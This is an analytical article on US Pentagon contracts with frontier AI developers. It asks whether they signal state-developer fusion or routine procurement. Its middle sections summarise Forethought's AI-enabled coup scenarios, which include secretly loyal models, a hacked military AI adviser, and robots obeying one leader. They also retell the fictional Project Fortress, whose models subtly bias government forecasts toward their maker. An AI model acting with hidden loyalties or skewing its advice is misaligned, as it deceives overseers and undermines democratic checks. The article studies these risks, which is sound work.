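# Defence and intelligence contracts with frontier AI developers as a sign of power concentration

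## What was signed, and what it could be a sign of

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States they are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (part of the rocket company SpaceX since 2026). *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies* (Hays, 2024) describes how OpenAI and Meta at first prohibited military work and how Google, after staff protests in 2018, promised not to build AI for weapons. During 2024 and 2025 the developers loosened these rules, built versions of their models for public agencies, partnered with defence firms and signed contracts with the US Department of Defense (commonly called the Pentagon, and renamed the Department of War by the Trump administration). Critics see the state and the developers growing into a single centre of power, while the Pentagon and the companies describe the contracts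 as the adoption of a useful commercial technology.

### The July 2025 awards

On 14 July 2025 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which works to speed up the Pentagon's use of data and AI, announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", meaning software that carries out a chain of tasks instead of only answering questions. CDAO (2025) listed warfighting, intelligence and business systems as areas of use and called its approach "commercial-first". OpenAI's agreement was a month older and is listed in the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). The other three are in the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025). The entry that seems to be xAI's is under the name of a San Francisco company, AIQ Phase LLC, without an explanation of how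 the two are linked.

The Pentagon, as the buyer, used nearly the same wording for all four contracts, describing them as prototypes for "critical national security challenges" in warfighting and in the department's internal business. The companies, as sellers, described the work differently. OpenAI (2025) wrote of administrative work such as health care for service members, acquisition data and cyber defence, and did not mention the warfighting part of its contract. Anthropic promised prototypes fine-tuned (trained further) on Pentagon data and an exchange of technical insights. *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) listed the Google cloud services and chips that the Pentagon "may deploy". xAI (2025) offered custom models and engineers with security clearances.

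The $200 million is each contract's ceiling, the most the government can spend under it. The Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 to each company at signing, about 1% of the ceiling. Gaps like this are ordinary in defence buying. On the same July day, the Air Force announced a maintenance contract for Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma worth up to $464 million and committed $15,000 to it. The four AI awards would total $800 million if the Pentagon took up every option. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* compared that with the $10 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI alone was then reporting.

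Each award is a "prototype other transaction agreement", a contract to build and test a trial system. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* (2025) explained that such agreements are binding but exempt from some of the regulations on traditional contracts. The CDAO pointed out that this makes them quick to sign, but it may also mean fewer of the checks that a critic would want. The reported end dates differ. The Pentagon's notices gave July 2026, Anthropic announced a two-year agreement, and HigherGov's *HQ08832590013*, a database record of Google's agreement, gives July 2027.

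Some of the work was meant for the Pentagon's classified networks. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) named two, SIPRNet for classified information and JWICS for top-secret material, both isolated from outside networks. The Pentagon rates cloud services for such work at Impact Level 6 (for Secret) and Impact Level 7 (above it). A developer therefore needs infrastructure with the right clearance, or a partner that has it. Anthropic's model Claude reached classified networks through Palantir, which sells data software to the military. Google had its own clearances.

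### The arrangements of 2024 and 2025

The July awards came eighteen months into a longer series of steps. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) first reported an early one. By November 2024, Hays found, Pentagon agencies were testing models from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly in small projects and often for clerical jobs such as sorting data. Hays attributed the developers' interest largely to the high cost of building their models and investors' desire for returns.

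AI developers often worked with the military through other companies. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reports that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, sold OpenAI's models to the Pentagon through its own cloud. OpenAI also agreed to work with Anduril, a defence technology start-up, on "national security missions", according to Newsio's *OpenAI wins $200 million U.S. defense contract* (2025), a repost of a CNBC report. R&D World reported on the spread of government editions such as ChatGPT Gov.

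On the civilian side, the General Services Administration, which purchases for the whole federal government, announced terms with OpenAI, in a deal GSA (2025) called the first of its kind, and then with Google. On the military side, HigherGov's *HB00012690001* records an agreement between OpenAI and US Cyber Command, and Google Cloud announced that its Gemini models would be available on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for three million staff. DW reported in May 2026 that 1.3 million of them had used the platform in its first five months, which puts the launch at about December 2025.

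| Group | Date | Arrangement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 16 June 2025 | OpenAI signs a prototype agreement with the CDAO, ceiling $200 million | Department of Defense |
| Contracts | 14 July 2025 | Anthropic signs on the same ceiling | Department of Defense |
| Contracts | 14 July 2025 | Google signs on the same ceiling | Department of Defense |
| Contracts | 14 July 2025 | xAI signs on the same ceiling | xAI |
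| Contracts | August 2025 | OpenAI offers ChatGPT to federal agencies at $1 per agency | GSA |
| Contracts | 16 October 2025 | Cyber Command buys AI platform training from OpenAI for up to $3.5 million | HigherGov |
| Government-specific models | January 2025 | OpenAI announces ChatGPT Gov | R&D World |
| Government-specific models | Months before June 2025 | Microsoft gains approval for its OpenAI-based service at the highest classification level | Washington Technology |
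| Government-specific models | June 2025 | Anthropic announces Claude Gov for national security customers | R&D World |
| Government-specific models | 16 June 2025 | OpenAI for Government includes custom national security models "on a limited basis" | OpenAI |
| Government-specific models | 14 July 2025 | xAI launches xAI for Government | xAI |
| Government-specific models | 21 August 2025 | Google launches Gemini for Government | GSA |
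| Government-specific models | About December 2025 | Gemini for Government becomes the first service on GenAI.mil, for unclassified work | Google Cloud |
| Changes of usage policy | 10 January 2024 | OpenAI removes "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses | The Intercept |
| Changes of usage policy | By November 2024 | Meta opens its Llama models to military work | Hays |
| Changes of usage policy | By November 2024 | Anthropic announces that military work with Claude is acceptable | Hays |
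| Partnerships with defence firms | November 2024 | Anthropic joins with Palantir and Amazon's cloud business | R&D World |
| Partnerships with defence firms | December 2024 | OpenAI joins with Anduril | Newsio |

Google's weapons pledge was still in force when Hays wrote in November 2024; Google loosened it later.

### Fusion and routine procurement

Power concentration means a small group gaining power over others that no institution can effectively check. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define the extreme form much more narrowly: AI enables one actor or a few to acquire power, they use it to disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Four prototype agreements fall far short of this. They are relevant because two of the possible routes to extreme concentration that Stead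 and Hobbs describe involve government buying: unequal access to the most advanced systems, and dependence on systems that have no remaining alternative.

The stronger claim about the contracts is that they are a sign of fusion, in which state and developer come to act as one centre of power, mutually dependent and unable to refuse or check each other. The contracts could instead be routine procurement, in which a government buys a commercial product at arm's length, from suppliers it can replace, under ordinary oversight. In routine procurement, a general who dislikes a supplier can find another, a company that dislikes a customer can walk away, and a congressional committee can find out what they agreed. Fusion would make these things impossible or prohibitively difficult. Real arrangements may well fall somewhere in between. One side may also dominate the other, which would be worrying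 without being fusion.

A contract can follow ordinary purchasing rules and still make an agency dependent on a supplier. The $1 offer of ChatGPT, for example, came through a standard federal purchasing schedule, and software firms often discount heavily to win customers. But people who use a tool for a year arrange their work around it. In September 2026 GSA announced a new offer, still discounted, under which agencies pay by how much they use. By then, an agency that had rebuilt its paperwork around ChatGPT might have found it more expensive to leave than to pay. The new pricing does not prove that any agency was in that position.

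### When an observation is a signal

A signal is an observation that is more likely if one account is true than if its rival is. The following example uses invented events and numbers to show why it matters how much more likely the observation is.

Suppose someone gives fusion a 20% probability and, for simplicity, gives routine procurement the other 80%. Then a developer opens a sales office for the military. This is 90% likely under fusion, but it is also 80% likely under routine procurement, since most companies with a customer that size would do it. Out of 100 possible worlds, fusion is true in 20, and 18 of those have the sales office. Routine procurement is true in the other 80, and 64 of those have it. Fusion is therefore true in 18 of the 82 worlds with a sales office, or about 22%, so the office barely changes the person's belief.

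Suppose that, instead of the sales office, a contract comes to light in which the developer agrees not to sell its best model to anyone else without the military's consent. Say this is 50% likely under fusion and 10% likely under routine procurement. The clause would then appear in 10 of the 20 fusion worlds and 8 of the other 80, so the probability of fusion given the clause is 10 out of 18, or about 56%. The clause is less likely under fusion than the sales office was, but it is much stronger evidence of fusion because it would be unusual under routine procurement.

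If the same person instead reads the contract and finds no such clause, 10 fusion worlds and 72 routine ones remain, and their belief drops to about 12%. The starting belief also matters a lot. Someone who began at 5% would reach only about 21% on seeing the clause. Two newspaper reports of one clause are one observation, and counting them twice can make someone confident in something false.

Most rows of the table look more like ordinary selling than like what the clause describes. A company seeking business from a customer with a budget of roughly a trillion dollars a year would probably relax its rules, set up a government division and look for partners with security clearances, whether or not the two were starting to fuse. A $200 million contract ceiling is about as likely in either case.

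### Five tests

Better evidence has to come from places where fusion and routine procurement lead one to expect different things. There are at least five.

1. Has either side become dependent on the other, or tied to it exclusively? Fusion should show up as fewer suppliers and a rising cost of switching. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September 2026 that the Pentagon was close to replacing one of its four developers on secret work. If officials' account of that move is right, it counts against dependence on any single company.

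2. Do state and developer work together where no outsider can check them? Secrecy by itself is a weak signal, because armies keep ordinary purchases secret too. Joint work that no court, committee or inspector could examine would be a stronger one. The Intercept had to sue for the 2025 contracts. It got more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, as Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, recounted, so a check existed and worked in part.

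3. Does the government get models that others cannot have? A secure edition of a commercial product is what a bank might order. A markedly more capable model, open to the military and closed to Congress, the courts and the public, would be much harder to square with routine procurement. xAI's announcement promised government customers "unique capabilities", which could mean either.

4. Who writes the limits on use, and can that party enforce them? In June 2025 OpenAI declared that every Pentagon use had to be consistent with its own policies. In July 2026 it said that its contracts ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These are the company's descriptions, and the contract wording may be looser.

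5. Can a developer refuse? Anthropic tried in February 2026, when it rejected a Pentagon demand to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk, a designation that shuts a company out of defence work. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), relaying Reuters and Al Jazeera, reported that an appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one in September and that Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. Losing a contract after a disagreement over terms is normal commerce. A penalty that also stops other defence contractors from using the company's products is a good deal harder to call normal.

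## The case that the contracts show state and developers merging

Two groups of people see these contracts as a sign that the state and AI developers are merging. One studies how very capable AI could help someone seize a government, and worries about where such arrangements lead. The other studies the military's long relationship with the technology industry, and thinks much of the merging has already happened.

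### How AI could make a seizure of power easier

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar base their argument about seizures of power on the fact that nobody can carry out a coup alone. A coup needs soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to keep offices running and workers to turn up the next morning, and any of them can refuse. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

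AI could replace these people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe AI that would beat the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and could operate robots that replace soldiers. They estimate that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies, if AI by then computes as efficiently as the human brain. A would-be ruler with such a workforce would not need to persuade anyone else to cooperate. The three say that AI in 2025 was nowhere near this capable, and that researchers disagree about whether and when it will be.

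Replacing people with machines would not be enough by itself to concentrate power, because an army of machines that reliably refused unlawful orders might be a better check than an army of humans. In this argument, the danger comes from three ways that check could fail, and a military contract is relevant to each in a different way.

Military robots might obey one leader. Forethought describes a scenario in which a military trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. Contracts matter a great deal here because they are one of the few places where someone outside the government can set limits on what a system will do. Forethought wants developers to write such limits into their terms of service, arguing that a government cannot change those terms alone. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, report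 for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, that the Pentagon insists on buying models free of supplier rules that restrict lawful military uses. Under this standard, known as "any lawful use", the law is still a limit, but a system that carries out every legal instruction could also carry out legal steps that prepare for an illegal one. However, the 2025 contracts pay for software that helps staff rather than replacing soldiers, and the staff can still refuse orders.

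The machines might also be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command, such as the head of the company that built them. Forethought thinks that nobody could do this to a prominent model today without colleagues noticing. It would become easier once AI systems did most of the research, since one compromised generation could build the next. The tampering would happen inside the company, possibly years before a contract brought the model into the military. Tests at the time of purchase might miss it, especially if the seller understands the model much better than the buyer.

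One clause in the 2025 contracts does suggest that kind of gap in knowledge. Biddle found that the four developers had agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", which means predicting for the Pentagon the dangers their own future models might bring. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the claim behind the clause dubious and its implications dangerous. Buyers often learn about a product's risks from its maker, and drug regulators review a company's own trials, but regulators have staff whose job is to question the company's claims. If the Pentagon has no equivalent, the clause is a small sign of dependence, though not of hidden loyalties, which a contract could not reveal.

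Finally, a few people might gain exclusive access to the best AI. This could happen because rising costs leave only one or two developers, because a leading company's AI speeds up its own research, or because a government merges the projects. It could also happen inside a single company, if executives or officials kept the strongest systems for themselves on security grounds. A contract for a model that nobody else may use would be a step in this direction. The July 2025 awards look more like a step away from it. They went to rival companies with equal contract ceilings, in line with Forethought's advice to buy from several suppliers, and the Pentagon has since opened Google's model to its staff at large.

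### Project Fortress

*Extreme power concentration*, published by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes a fictional scenario in which the state and AI developers merge without a coup. In 2029 a company called Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Its rivals, some of them Chinese, are only months behind. The US government, fearing China, creates Project Fortress, which puts all American AI development under a classified council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

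By 2032 AI companies produce most federal tax revenue and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. The president proposes blocking a merger between Apex and Paradox AI that would give the combined firm 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict economic collapse and a Chinese lead if the merger is blocked, and the proposal fails. Those models run on Apex technology and favour Apex in ways too subtle for weaker models to detect. By 2035 the executives could openly take over the council, but they don't need to, because their systems already draft most of its proposals and evaluate the options.

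The government in this story loses its independence because it relies on a company it is supposed to control for forecasts, advice and security. This is close to the definition of fusion, and it begins with a supply arrangement, so the story is useful for thinking about contracts. 80,000 Hours stresses that the story is stylised and does not refer to any real company.

The 2025 agreements lack two features of the story. The first is the decision to put all development under a single secret body. Forethought notes that a congressional commission has already called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, but the Pentagon's awards kept four separate companies in competition. The second is Apex's enormous lead. If a rival had a model about as good as Apex's, someone could rerun the merger forecast and expose the bias. The risk-forecasting clause is probably the nearest real parallel, since it also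 involves a company telling the government what to expect from the company's own technology, but officials can compare forecasts from four companies.

### The industry around the contracts

In *Militarising Big Tech*, the anthropologist Roberto González argues that the technology industry and the military in the United States are "increasingly fused" through finance, joint projects, research and infrastructure. His argument does not depend on future AI.

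In-Q-Tel, an investment fund for the intelligence agencies, invested about $2 million in Palantir in its early days. Palantir and Google worked on Project Maven, which uses AI to find targets in drone and satellite footage. Pentagon-funded research led to Apple's assistant Siri and to techniques behind Google's search engine. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle provide cloud computing to the military.

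The same history also shows that these ties can loosen. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) describes how defence contracts for silicon chips helped to create Silicon Valley in the 1950s, and how the two sides drifted apart from the 1990s, when selling to consumers paid better. Relations worsened after Edward Snowden disclosed government spying in 2013, and Apple later refused to unlock a dead gunman's phone for the FBI. Companies that had depended heavily on the military were able to walk away from it, which they could no longer do if they merged with the state.

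Critics point to four mechanisms that they think make leaving, or being checked, harder.

The Bulletin studied nine AI firms that had recently won awards from the CDAO or owned a large stake in a winner. Their spending on defence lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in ten years. Between 2022 and 2024, the firms and their employees raised their campaign contributions to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy by about 60%. The lobbying spending grew fast, but from a low base. Toh and Ayoub put Lockheed Martin's at $11.7 million in 2025 alone, although the two counts may not cover the same things. Lobbying is also weak evidence of a merger, because companies lobby people who might refuse their requests.

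The Army has brought in people from technology companies. Michael Obadal left Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, to become under secretary of the Army. He has said he will give up his remaining shares and stay out of most matters that affect Anduril's finances. In 2025 the Army also made four executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise on AI strategy. The Army says they have no part in its contracts with private companies, but Toh and Ayoub think their advice could still increase sales. This is better evidence than the lobbying, because executives from companies that sell AI are helping the Army decide what it needs. But it involves a handful of people, and the more powerful appointments the critics list went mostly to people from Anduril, Scale AI and investment firms, not frontier AI developers.

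Toh and Ayoub worry that AI may end up "replacing one form of market concentration with another". They have a good case about Palantir, which is not a frontier AI developer. The Army has merged 75 contracts with Palantir into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Some of Palantir's apparent competitors use its components, and Anthropic's model reached the military through Palantir's and Amazon's systems. The case is weaker for frontier developers. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* reports that in 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for classified work, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX.

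Dependence on a few suppliers is also normal in American defence. The Bulletin recounts a 1993 Pentagon dinner at which William Perry, then deputy secretary of defense, told the industry to expect deep cuts. Within about two decades, mergers had left five large firms, which now receive about a third of the department's annual contract spending. Concentration among AI suppliers therefore does little to show that the state and developers are merging, because ordinary Pentagon procurement is concentrated too. For the same reason, calling the AI contracts routine is not very reassuring.

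Intelligence units can classify what they spend on AI, and the military does not publish its inventories of AI systems, so Toh and Ayoub could assemble only a partial picture. They also doubt that the Pentagon itself always gets enough data from suppliers to test what it buys.

Brian Chen, Tina Park and Alex Pasternack argue in *Booming Military Spending on AI is a Windfall for Tech* (2025) that these mechanisms form a loop, in which companies that become essential to defence can shield themselves from oversight and then turn public power to their own profit. This comes closer to describing power concentration than the critics' other claims. But it is a prediction, made a month before the July awards, and Anthropic's case does not fit it easily. The military used Anthropic's model in combat operations, yet the company could not stop the Pentagon from labelling it a supply-chain risk.

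### China's military-civil fusion

China has a declared policy of "fusion", the word that critics use as an accusation. Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015, and in January 2017 the Communist Party created a central commission for it, chaired by Xi. The government's AI development plan of July 2017 called for AI technology to move in both directions between military and civilian users.

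The strategy requires less of private firms than its name suggests. Officials mostly rely on incentives such as investment funds, special industrial zones and easier entry to military contracting, and the strategy is not itself a law ordering companies to hand over their technology. Firms face compulsion from other sources. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to support state intelligence work, and the party has committees inside many large private companies. A firm that objected could not count on an independent court.

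In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai found that China had made uneven progress in carrying out military-civil fusion, a policy its planners had based partly on their study of the American system. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou reviewed more than 2,800 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence firms and research institutes were still leading suppliers, but many younger private companies had begun to win work.

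The two countries' goals look similar, since both want their militaries to adopt civilian AI quickly. When the Pentagon announced the 2026 agreements, it said that it and the companies "share the conviction" that American leadership in AI is indispensable to national security. But if Beijing copied part of its policy from Washington, similar goals do not show that Washington is moving towards Beijing.

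A better way to compare the American and Chinese arrangements is to look at what happens to a company that refuses. American developers signed by choice and in competition with each other, and Anthropic could take its dispute to court. American law also allows some compulsion, since the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president require firms to prioritize government orders. On present evidence, the American arrangements are much looser than the Chinese ones, though pressure on companies that refuse narrows the gap.

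### From office software to control of force

The case is weakest where it infers control over armed force from the tools the Pentagon bought. Using a chatbot to summarise procurement rules, for example, does not involve commanding armed forces.

That description of the tools was already out of date by early 2026. In January Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force and then launched seven projects, which The Nation (2026) describes as ranging from business processes to support for battlefield decisions. Toh and Ayoub report that the military used Claude in the attack on Venezuela that month, and in the February strikes on Iran to analyse intelligence and identify targets. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the Iran war. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that AI tools helped them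 combine intelligence, rank targets and put together strike packages, and predicts that AI agents that take actions themselves will come next.

OpenAI's technology has also come close to weapons. The Pentagon launched a $100 million contest for software that lets a commander direct swarms of drones. Applied Intuition, which submitted a successful entry, plans to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken orders into machine-readable instructions.

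People still approved the targets and gave the orders in these operations, or were supposed to. Toh and Ayoub warn that commanders may become too willing to accept what the software recommends. An officer who approves every name on a list is a much weaker check than the rules assume. This gives the software influence over the use of force, but it does not give one person an army that cannot refuse orders. Forethought's military scenarios require fully autonomous systems in place of soldiers, though not everywhere, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other units did not intervene.

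The argument can also be made without robots. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most military staff rely on the same AI adviser because it is better than the others. A few officers with access to the most advanced hacking tools break into it and make it tell everyone at once that a coup has the army's support and has already succeeded. Coups often work by looking inevitable, so this might be enough. The scenario requires hacking ability far beyond what the defenders have, and one adviser that nearly everyone trusts. Contracts have some bearing on the second requirement. GenAI.mil launched with a single model, Google's. If that had stayed the only one, GenAI.mil would have been a more worrying purchase than the drone contest, even though it is ordinary office software. Having several developers on the Pentagon's networks makes the scenario harder to bring about, provided that staff actually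 use more than one.

Forethought also describes how an elected leader could remove checks gradually. Governments lack the staff to use many of their powers fully. Cheap AI labour could let a leader watch far more people and enforce laws selectively against opponents, without relying on officials who might refuse or talk to the press. This would take analysis tools rather than weapons, and the government already has some of the data. Toh and Ayoub note that the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data from commercial brokers, and they argue that obtaining such data about Americans should often require a warrant. A contract term allowing "any lawful use" offers little protection against this kind of practice as long as the government considers it lawful.

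## The case that the contracts are routine procurement

The Pentagon and the developers both describe the 2025 awards as the purchase of a useful commercial technology. Both benefit from that description, since one has to justify its spending and the others want more sales. But lawyers who specialise in government purchasing, and have nothing to sell, also find much in these deals that is ordinary. Put together, their case rests on five premises:

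1. Armies buy every general-purpose technology, and AI is one.
2. Much of the work is clerical.
3. The Pentagon hired several rivals at once.
4. The contracts are short trials.
5. The same companies sell much the same models to everyone.

If all five are true, the contracts look like those any large organisation would sign, and they can be explained without a merger of state and developer.

### Buying AI as ordinary software

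In its July 2025 announcement, the CDAO described a "commercial-first approach", and Doug Matty, who then ran the office, spoke of "leveraging commercially available solutions". The office was also giving military commands access to many of the latest models through an Army workspace that runs on Ask Sage, a commercial platform. The Pentagon was already used to buying AI from many firms. In *The U.S. defense and homeland security departments have paid $700 million*, Hays (2024) counted about $670 million in AI contracts to nearly 323 companies in the two years after ChatGPT's release, an average of roughly $2 million each. The largest, for $117 million, went to ECS, an IT contractor.

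In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains that federal agencies mostly buy AI under the rules for commercial goods, meaning goods already sold on the open market. Under those rules, an agency starts from the seller's standard terms, including its limits on use. If the agency wants broader rights than other customers have, the seller must agree and often asks for more money. An agency that adds an AI feature to its existing office software usually keeps the terms of the old licence. On this account, a developer that forbids some uses of its model is doing what contractors routinely do, and the limits alone don't show that power is shifting from the state to the company.

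The July 2025 awards, however, took a different legal route, as prototype agreements whose terms the two sides negotiated. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590013* (2025), the database record of Google's award, lists no commercial-item procedure, and the Pentagon paid for the work from its research and development budget. "Commercial-first" therefore fits the companies and products the Pentagon chose better than it fits the contracts. The offer of ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 is a much purer example of commercial buying.

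In 2025 it was reasonable to describe the work as clerical. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the armed services were using generative AI for tasks such as technical support and finding files. Google Cloud (2025) described its service on GenAI.mil as a tool for "unclassified business processes". OpenAI cited a trial in which Pennsylvania state employees saved about 105 minutes a day on routine tasks, though that figure comes from the seller and from a civilian office.

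From the start, the awards covered warfighting as well as clerical work, and Albon found that the Pentagon had not specified which missions they would support. By early 2026 the military was using Claude to help identify targets. Armies have always bought the same trucks to carry stationery and ammunition, so defenders of the routine view can concede that the work is not only clerical without weakening their case much, though they can no longer offer the reassurance that it is harmless.

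The evidence for competition is stronger. HigherGov records Google's agreement as openly competed, although it gives no number of bidders. The developers also undercut each other, which a supplier that could dictate terms would have no reason to do. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025) reports that xAI offered its Grok models to federal agencies for $0.42 each until March 2027, compared with OpenAI's $1 a year. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed further agreements that it said would prevent "AI vendor lock", according to PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute*.

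A military with four suppliers under contract can still depend on one of them. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, notes that Anthropic was the first frontier developer on classified networks. She cites a Washington Post report that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic withdrew it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. Six months later, officials expected to finish moving classified work to other models by October. If both accounts are right, the military could replace Anthropic, but needed more than half a year to do so and was at war for part of that time.

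The contracts are short trials that end one or two years after signing unless renewed. However, if the Pentagon held a competition for a prototype and the prototype succeeds, federal law lets it award a production contract without holding another. Rivals therefore have their best chance during the trial period, and a company that does well in it may not have to compete again for some time.

The case for routine procurement rests partly on other customers being able to buy the same products. GSA put Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT on the purchasing schedule that all federal agencies use. On the day of its Pentagon award, xAI announced that any federal office could buy its products, and described its search and tool-use features as "industry-leading commercial products". OpenAI's government programme also serves NASA, the Treasury and the National Institutes of Health. A week before its Pentagon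 award, Anthropic announced that more than 10,000 staff at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory would get Claude. The custom national security models that several developers offer do not fit this premise, because a bank or a university cannot order them.

### Integrated circuits

The best-documented comparison is with the integrated circuit, a chip that combines many transistors on one piece of silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first one in 1958 without government funding, though he knew the military was interested. Private buyers were sceptical, and IBM, then the largest private customer for semiconductors, decided not to use the chips in its new computers. The government created the market when NASA chose integrated circuits for the prototype of the Apollo guidance computer in 1962 and the Air Force chose them for the Minuteman II missile soon afterwards.

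For the first two years or so, almost nobody else bought them. Slomovic (1988), in *Anteing Up*, gives these figures, of which the government purchases for 1962 to 1964 are estimates:

| Year | Government share | Bought by the US government ($ million) | Bought by all customers ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 16 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 41 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 79 |
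| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 148 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 228 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 312 |

Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, puts the government's share of the chip market at 10% by 1978. His figure for 1965 is 55%, well below Slomovic's, so the speed of the fall is uncertain, though both series show one. Government purchases grew almost thirtyfold between 1962 and 1968, but the commercial market grew faster, partly because military orders had made chips cheap. Each doubling of total output cut production costs by 20 to 30%.

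The state had opportunities to take control and mostly did not. Managers at Bell Labs, which invented the transistor in 1947, feared the military would classify it, so they told the services only a week before the public announcement. The military did not classify it. Later, the Pentagon required its chip suppliers to arrange a "second source", meaning another company that could make an identical part. This protected the military against losing a supplier and spread technical knowledge among competitors.

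By the 1970s the military's influence on the chip industry had shrunk with its share of the market. In 1980 the Pentagon began a programme to develop very fast military chips, budgeted at a little over $200 million. Mowery reports that the programme cost nearly $900 million and missed its objectives. Some large manufacturers, including Intel and Advanced Micro Devices, stayed out partly because they feared security restrictions on what they could sell elsewhere.

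The state's semiconductor purchases did not give it lasting control, but they left it dependent on an industry in which it had become a minor customer. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) was still examining how to guarantee the Pentagon access to at least one advanced chip factory in the United States over the next 10 to 20 years. The industry also gained influence in Washington, and Slomovic credits its lobbying for a 1986 trade agreement that limited Japanese competition.

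Frontier AI developers start in roughly the same position as chipmakers in the late 1970s, with most of their revenue coming from customers other than the Pentagon. This makes it harder for the Pentagon to control them through its spending, which supports the view that the contracts are routine. But the comparison is weakened by the fact that a developer running its model in the cloud may be able to monitor and change it, while a chipmaker can do neither with a chip it has sold. It is also weakened because no developer will give a rival what it needs to make an identical copy of its best model. The Pentagon can buy several different models instead, but a task that staff have built around one may not work as well on another.

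### Cloud contracts and Project Maven

In 2013 the CIA gave Amazon a contract worth up to $600 million over ten years to build a private cloud for the intelligence agencies. IBM protested, but a federal court let the award stand. For several years Amazon was the agencies' main commercial cloud supplier for top-secret work, the kind of dependence that worries critics of the AI contracts. In 2020 the CIA ended the exclusive arrangement by dividing the successor contract among Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM. Amazon kept some of its advantage, and in 2021 the National Security Agency chose it for another contract, reportedly worth up to $10 billion.

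The Pentagon also tried to use a single supplier, awarding Microsoft a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion in 2019. Amazon sued, arguing that President Trump's hostility to its founder, Jeff Bezos, had influenced the choice, and a judge halted the work while the case continued. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021 and in December 2022 split a replacement worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

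The Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract is probably the most helpful precedent for the routine view. Amazon challenged the exclusive award to Microsoft, and the Pentagon ended up with four suppliers. But the military now depends on those four for much of its computing, and three of them have a large stake in frontier AI. Google is a frontier developer, Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. The Claude models that Anthropic built for national security customers run on Amazon's infrastructure. These contracts don't give the companies or the state control over the other, but a new AI developer that wants to serve the military on classified networks may need help from one of these suppliers.

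When Google withdrew from Project Maven, the drone-footage programme, the Pentagon continued with other suppliers. About 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the work and some resigned. In June 2018 the company told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Hays reports that in 2024 Palantir received a contract worth up to $480 million over five years to expand access to the Maven system.

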